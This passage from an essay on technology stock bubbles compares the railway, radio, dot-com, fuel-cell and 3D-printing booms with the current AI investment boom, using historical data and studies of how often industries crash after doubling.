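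This is fairly good evidence that investors in the 1920s could tell strong inventions from weak ones, but it doesn't show that they paid the right price for either. Nicholas also found that high-technology companies earned no significant excess return over low-technology companies for most of the 1930s, as one would expect if investors had judged the difference between them about right. But both groups could have been overpriced in 1929.

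The economist Irving Fisher, in *The stock market crash*, gave the application of science to industry as a prime reason to expect higher earnings. People have mocked his optimism ever since, but McGrattan and Prescott defend it in *The Stock Market Crash of 1929*. They estimated the value of companies' capital and concluded that overvalued shares did not cause the crash. Their claim is about what investors could reasonably have believed in 1929, before anyone knew that a depression was coming, and investors who held their shares until 1932 still lost money.

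Radio is the clearest example of a technology that kept spreading after its shares collapsed. American sales of radio equipment grew from $60 million in 1922 to $843 million in 1929, according to Taylor's *RCA and the Roaring Twenties*. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which made radios and owned the broadcaster NBC, rose about 200-fold during the 1920s, then fell 98% between September 1929 and May 1932. Yet the proportion of American homes with a radio rose from 46% in 1930 to 67% in 1935, during the Depression.

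Investors in radio had picked the right industry and, in RCA, one of its strongest companies, which went on to help develop television. Yet according to *More Lessons Of History* (Shread, 2001), RCA's shares traded at 72 times earnings at their peak and didn't return to their 1929 price until 1966. Buyers of weaker companies did worse. Kolster Radio, which made receivers, rose from $10 to $95 between 1927 and 1929 and filed for bankruptcy in 1930.

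### Internet and telecom shares, 1995 to 2002

The Nasdaq index closed at 1,005 on August 9, 1995, the day the browser company Netscape listed its shares. It peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and had fallen 77% to 1,185 by September 2002, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*. Someone who bought the index on the day Netscape listed would still have been 18% ahead at the bottom, while someone who bought at the peak had to wait 15 years to break even, or nearly 18 after inflation.

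Internet shares rose well before most people were online. In Pew Research Center surveys, about 14% of American adults used the internet in 1995, about half in 2000, and about 60% in 2002. American online retail sales grew by roughly 60% in the two years after 2000, while internet shares were collapsing. As with railways and radio, investors could learn almost nothing from the crash about whether people would keep using the technology.

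Forecasts of profit were much less accurate than forecasts of use. At the peak in 2000, analysts expected S&P 500 earnings to grow by 18.6% a year over the long term. Five years of such growth would have raised operating earnings from about $56 a share in 2000 to about $132 in 2005. Instead, operating earnings fell by almost a third in 2001 and reached about $76 in 2005, an average growth rate of 6% a year.

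In telecommunications, even the forecasts of use were wrong. In May 2000, an executive of WorldCom's internet business was still telling audiences that traffic doubled every 100 days, more than twelvefold growth a year. Measurements by Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman suggested that it was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, doubling annually multiplies traffic by 8, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 2,000. A company that built for the faster rate could go bankrupt even though demand was growing 100% a year. Odlyzko estimates that new long-distance fibre networks in the United States cost on the order of $100 billion, and much of that fibre carried no traffic for years.

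Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, is the closest parallel to Nvidia among the suppliers of the internet boom. It was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its annual sales had tripled by 2025, but its shares didn't pass their 2000 peak until December of that year.

It was also hard to identify the winning retailers. At $86 a share, the online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than its established rival Toys "R" Us, although its sales for all of 1999 equalled a single day's sales at Toys "R" Us. It closed in March 2001 with its shares at 9 cents. Amazon's shares also fell by more than 90%, but at their 2001 low they were still worth about four times their 1997 listing price. Before the crash, both companies had told investors much the same thing, that a company should grow quickly and worry about profit later. Google did not list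 until 2004, the year Facebook was founded, so people buying internet shares in 2000 could not have owned two of the companies that later profited most. This fits Hobijn and Jovanovic's argument that the eventual winners are often not yet listed when a new technology first moves the stock market.

### The value of a new name

Some companies' shares rose when they changed nothing but their names. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that adopted internet-related names in 1998 and 1999, many by adding ".com". The companies' shares had an average abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The gain did not reverse afterwards, and it did not depend on how much business the company did on the internet.

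Rau points out in *Name Changes* that academics normally treat a name change as cosmetic. Yet share prices rose when companies took internet names, and the gain was no larger for companies with more internet business. A larger gain for those companies would be expected if investors were responding to news of a real change in business. Because these price rises had almost nothing to do with what the technology could do or how many people used it, they offer a rare chance to measure a false signal.

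Cooper, Rau and three other economists found in 2005 that companies that did the opposite after the crash, dropping ".com" from their names, had abnormal returns of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. Many of the companies in both studies were small, with shares that few people traded, so the percentages are unlikely to apply to a company the size of Microsoft.

### Fuel cells and 3D printers

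Fuel cells make electricity from hydrogen without burning it, and around 2000 investors expected them to power homes and cars. Plug Power planned to sell home generators through General Electric from 2001. Its shares listed at $15 in October 1999 and traded at about $150 the following March. DaimlerChrysler, which owned part of the Canadian fuel-cell maker Ballard, aimed to have fuel-cell cars on the market by 2004.

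Neither plan worked out. The home generators never found a mass market, and Toyota's Mirai, one of the first fuel-cell cars on general sale, did not arrive until December 2014. By late 2002 Plug's shares cost less than $10. The fall was justified, but probably not because investors foresaw the disappointment. The shares started to fall with the rest of the Nasdaq in spring 2000, before the company had missed its launch date, when investors were probably selling everything that resembled a technology share.

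Plug's shares soared again in 2020 and early 2021 and then lost more than 90% of their value. A large new use for fuel cells appeared in 2025, when companies began installing them to power AI data centres. The best-known supplier was Bloom Energy, which did not exist during the first boom.

Industry was already using 3D printers, and investors were betting that households would too. Shares in 3D Systems, which sold both industrial machines and a home printer called the Cube, rose from about $10 at the start of 2012 to $96 in January 2014. In 2013, its rival Stratasys bought MakerBot, which made desktop printers, for about $400 million in shares. But few households wanted a 3D printer. 3D Systems stopped making the Cube at the end of 2015, when its shares were below $9.

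The company's revenue rose from $513 million in 2013 to $666 million in 2015. Its share price fell while its sales grew, as had happened with the railways, but this time investors were right to lower their expectations for the product that had excited them most, cheap home printers. These did not sell in the millions until the 2020s, and Chinese companies such as Bambu Lab made many of them.

### The scores

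| Boom | Did prices rise before wide use? | Did use arrive? | Did early shareholders profit? | Did the crash mean failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British railways, 1840s | Yes | Yes, at lower revenue per mile than promised | Those from the 1830s often did, those from 1845 mostly did not | No |
| American radio, 1920s | Partly, since sales were already growing fast | Yes | Yes, if they sold by 1929 | No |
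| Internet and telecoms, 1995–2002 | Yes | Yes, but traffic grew more slowly than promised | A few did very well | No |
| Fuel cells, 1999–2000 | Yes | Not in homes, barely in cars | Only if they sold within months | Mostly, for those uses |
| Consumer 3D printing, 2012–14 | Yes | About a decade late | Only if they sold early | For that generation of products |

Stock prices rose before or alongside wide use in all five cases, including the two where wide use did not come on time. A boom therefore shows that investors expect a technology to spread, but by itself it does little to distinguish technologies that spread on time, like the internet, from those that don't, like the fuel cell.

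Some important technologies, such as lasers and polyester, became part of everyday life without a boom and bust. Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, chosen without regard to whether their shares had boomed. They think a bubble is more likely when nobody knows how a technology will make money, when the public can buy shares in companies that do nothing else, when a simple story aligns investors' beliefs, and when many investors are inexperienced. Only the first condition has much to do with the technology. The last can't be necessary, because Campbell and Turner found that few railway investors were naive.

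Their best example is the arc lamp designed by Charles Brush. It lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1879, and wealthy local investors who knew the business funded the company privately. In London, where small investors could buy lighting shares and pay two weeks later, the same lamp helped to set off a bubble in the spring of 1882. In mid-May the main British company lost £600,000 of its value in three days. Anyone following share prices would have seen dramatic changes in London and nothing in Cleveland, although the lamp was the same.

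The evidence on size is more consistent and suggests that markets overestimate. Railway revenue per mile, telecom traffic and S&P 500 earnings all grew less than investors or analysts had expected. *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022), a study of more than a million patents, estimates that during bubbles an innovation raised its maker's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices barely moved, although their profits suffered. Investors seem to have believed in each company's invention without working out which other companies it would hurt, so prices during a bubble are an especially poor guide to which companies will succeed.

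Markets have sometimes judged new technologies better. Lehmann-Hasemeyer and Streb (2016), in *The Berlin Stock Exchange in Imperial Germany*, examined 474 companies that listed between 1892 and 1913. Investors paid relatively high first prices for the innovative ones, and those shares did not underperform in the long run. Electrical and chemical companies were transforming German industry at the time, so investors don't always overpay for innovative companies during a technological revolution.

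### How often industries crash after doubling

Famous bubbles are a biased sample because people remember the booms that ended in a crash. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) instead looked at every American industry whose shares had at least doubled over two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. It also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude shares that were only recovering from earlier losses. It found 40 such cases between 1928 and 2012, and counted how often the industry's shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years.

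| Rise over two years, alone and relative to the market | Crashed, United States | Crashed, other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any industry at any time | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

An industry whose share prices had doubled was almost four times as likely to crash as an industry picked at random. But the average return over the next two years was about zero, in line with the broader market, because the 19 industries that didn't crash gained 46%. For example, shares in American health companies doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

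Betting against a boom was hard even for someone who had identified it correctly. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices kept rising for about six months after meeting the definition, and gained another 30% on average. Individual shares can take longer to fall. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* reports research on shares that doubled quickly and later lost at least half their value. About a quarter of them took more than a year after their peak to lose that much, and the sample excludes shares that did not crash.

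The AI boom has already produced an early call of this kind. Rogelberg (2026) reported in March that John Higgins of the research firm Capital Economics thought the AI share bubble had already burst. Nvidia's shares peaked in October. Higgins was judging by valuations, and the S&P 500's forward P/E did keep falling, so his claim was more defensible than its timing suggests. An investor who sold chip shares because of it would still have missed months of gains.

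Greenwood and colleagues also compared the run-ups that crashed with those that didn't. Crashes were more likely when volatility had been increasing, when more companies had issued new shares, when younger companies had risen more than older ones, when the whole market was expensive relative to its earnings, and when most of the gain had come in the second of the two years. In the American data, high trading volume did not distinguish the two groups. Sales growth didn't either, because nearly all of these industries were growing fast. Real revenue is therefore weak evidence that AI shares are safe, since most of the industries that crashed also had it.

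The 40 cases provide less evidence than 40 independent booms would, because four are parts of the dot-com boom and another four belong to 1929. If they amount to about a dozen separate booms, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 80%. Greenwood and colleagues tested eleven features, and some would have looked useful by luck. Six still passed after they adjusted the tests so that about a tenth of accepted findings should be false, and several also worked in a sample of 107 run-ups in other countries. Many of those run-ups happened during the same worldwide booms, so they are only partly independent.

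In this study, a crash means only a fall in price. The industries that crashed include cars and electrical equipment in 1929 and computer hardware and software in 2000. Nvidia's fall of more than 40% from its October 2026 peak is large enough to count as a crash if the rest of its industry fell as far. Given the earlier crashes, though, it would be weak evidence that AI had stopped improving or spreading.

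### Choosing the cases afterwards

The scores depend on when one assigns them. British railways looked like a failed speculation in 1837, a triumph in 1844 and a disaster in 1849. In 1855, *The Economist* praised them as engineering but still wrote that "commercially, they are great failures" (quoted by Odlyzko). Scored in 2016, consumer 3D printing would have received a plain "no" for use. If fuel cells spread widely in the 2030s, someone will probably describe the investors of 2000 as early rather than wrong.

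Historians also choose which technologies to study after learning how important they became. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* covers 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, and identifies a bubble in 73% of them. The bubbles were larger for more radical innovations, but because the sample includes only major innovations, this doesn't show that a big AI bubble would be a sign of an important technology. Showing that would also require knowing how often minor or useless inventions produced bubbles, and nobody has a complete list of those.

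Including two disappointments alongside three successes shows that failures happen, but the 3-to-2 ratio reflects the choice of cases and isn't a sound basis for estimating AI's chances. The cases also aren't fully independent, since internet and fuel-cell shares crashed in the same spring, partly because the same investors were leaving the market.

### How AI differs

The companies behind AI have much stronger revenue than the internet shops of 2000 did. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, and the three largest cloud businesses have combined sales of about $440 billion a year. Econofact notes that people and firms have adopted AI chatbots much faster than earlier computing technologies. The S&P 500's forward P/E was also lower, at 17.7 in early November 2026 compared with about 25 in March 2000, though that is reassuring only if the profit forecasts are sound.

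Most of the companies paying for the data centres were very profitable before the boom, and could survive if AI earned them little. That was also true of many railways in 1845. The York and North Midland, in which the novelist Charlotte Brontë had invested, had paid dividends of 10% for years. Profitable lines like this one rushed to build branches and buy other lines, and the new track earned much less than the old. Brontë's shares were issued at £50, rose to £120 and were worth £20 by the end of 1849. Amazon's shops and Alphabet's search engine may likewise keep the companies solvent without protecting their shareholders, since Amazon is already spending more cash than it takes in.

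The AI boom is still smaller than the railway boom was, relative to the economy. Odlyzko calculated in 2010 that British railway spending in 1847 was about 7% of GDP, equivalent to more than $1 trillion in the American economy of 2010. Furman estimates data centre spending in 2026 at 2.5% of GDP. But chips may last about five years, whereas railway track lasts for decades, and passengers kept using it long after the original shareholders had taken their losses. If AI companies overbuild, the chips will lose most of their value before demand catches up, though the buildings and power connections will keep much of theirs.

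Whether society gains when investors lose is a separate dispute. *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth* (Morck, 2021) argues that manias may be useful because innovators keep little of the benefit they create, so investors would otherwise fund too little innovation. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) asked three historians of bubbles about the comforting version of the railway story and found them less enthusiastic.

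London's experience with electric light suggests that a fall in share prices can slow a technology's adoption. After the bubble of 1882, British companies lost years in which they could have learned to run the new systems, and Parliament passed a law that slowed adoption further. London still had little electric light in the 1890s, when Paris and New York were lit. Railway companies in the 1840s kept building after their shares collapsed because they had already spent too much to stop. An AI laboratory that pays for its computing with investors' money would find it harder to continue. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue, and if investors stopped covering such losses, it would have to train fewer models. A fall in AI shares could therefore slow progress even if the investors who sold were wrong about the technology.
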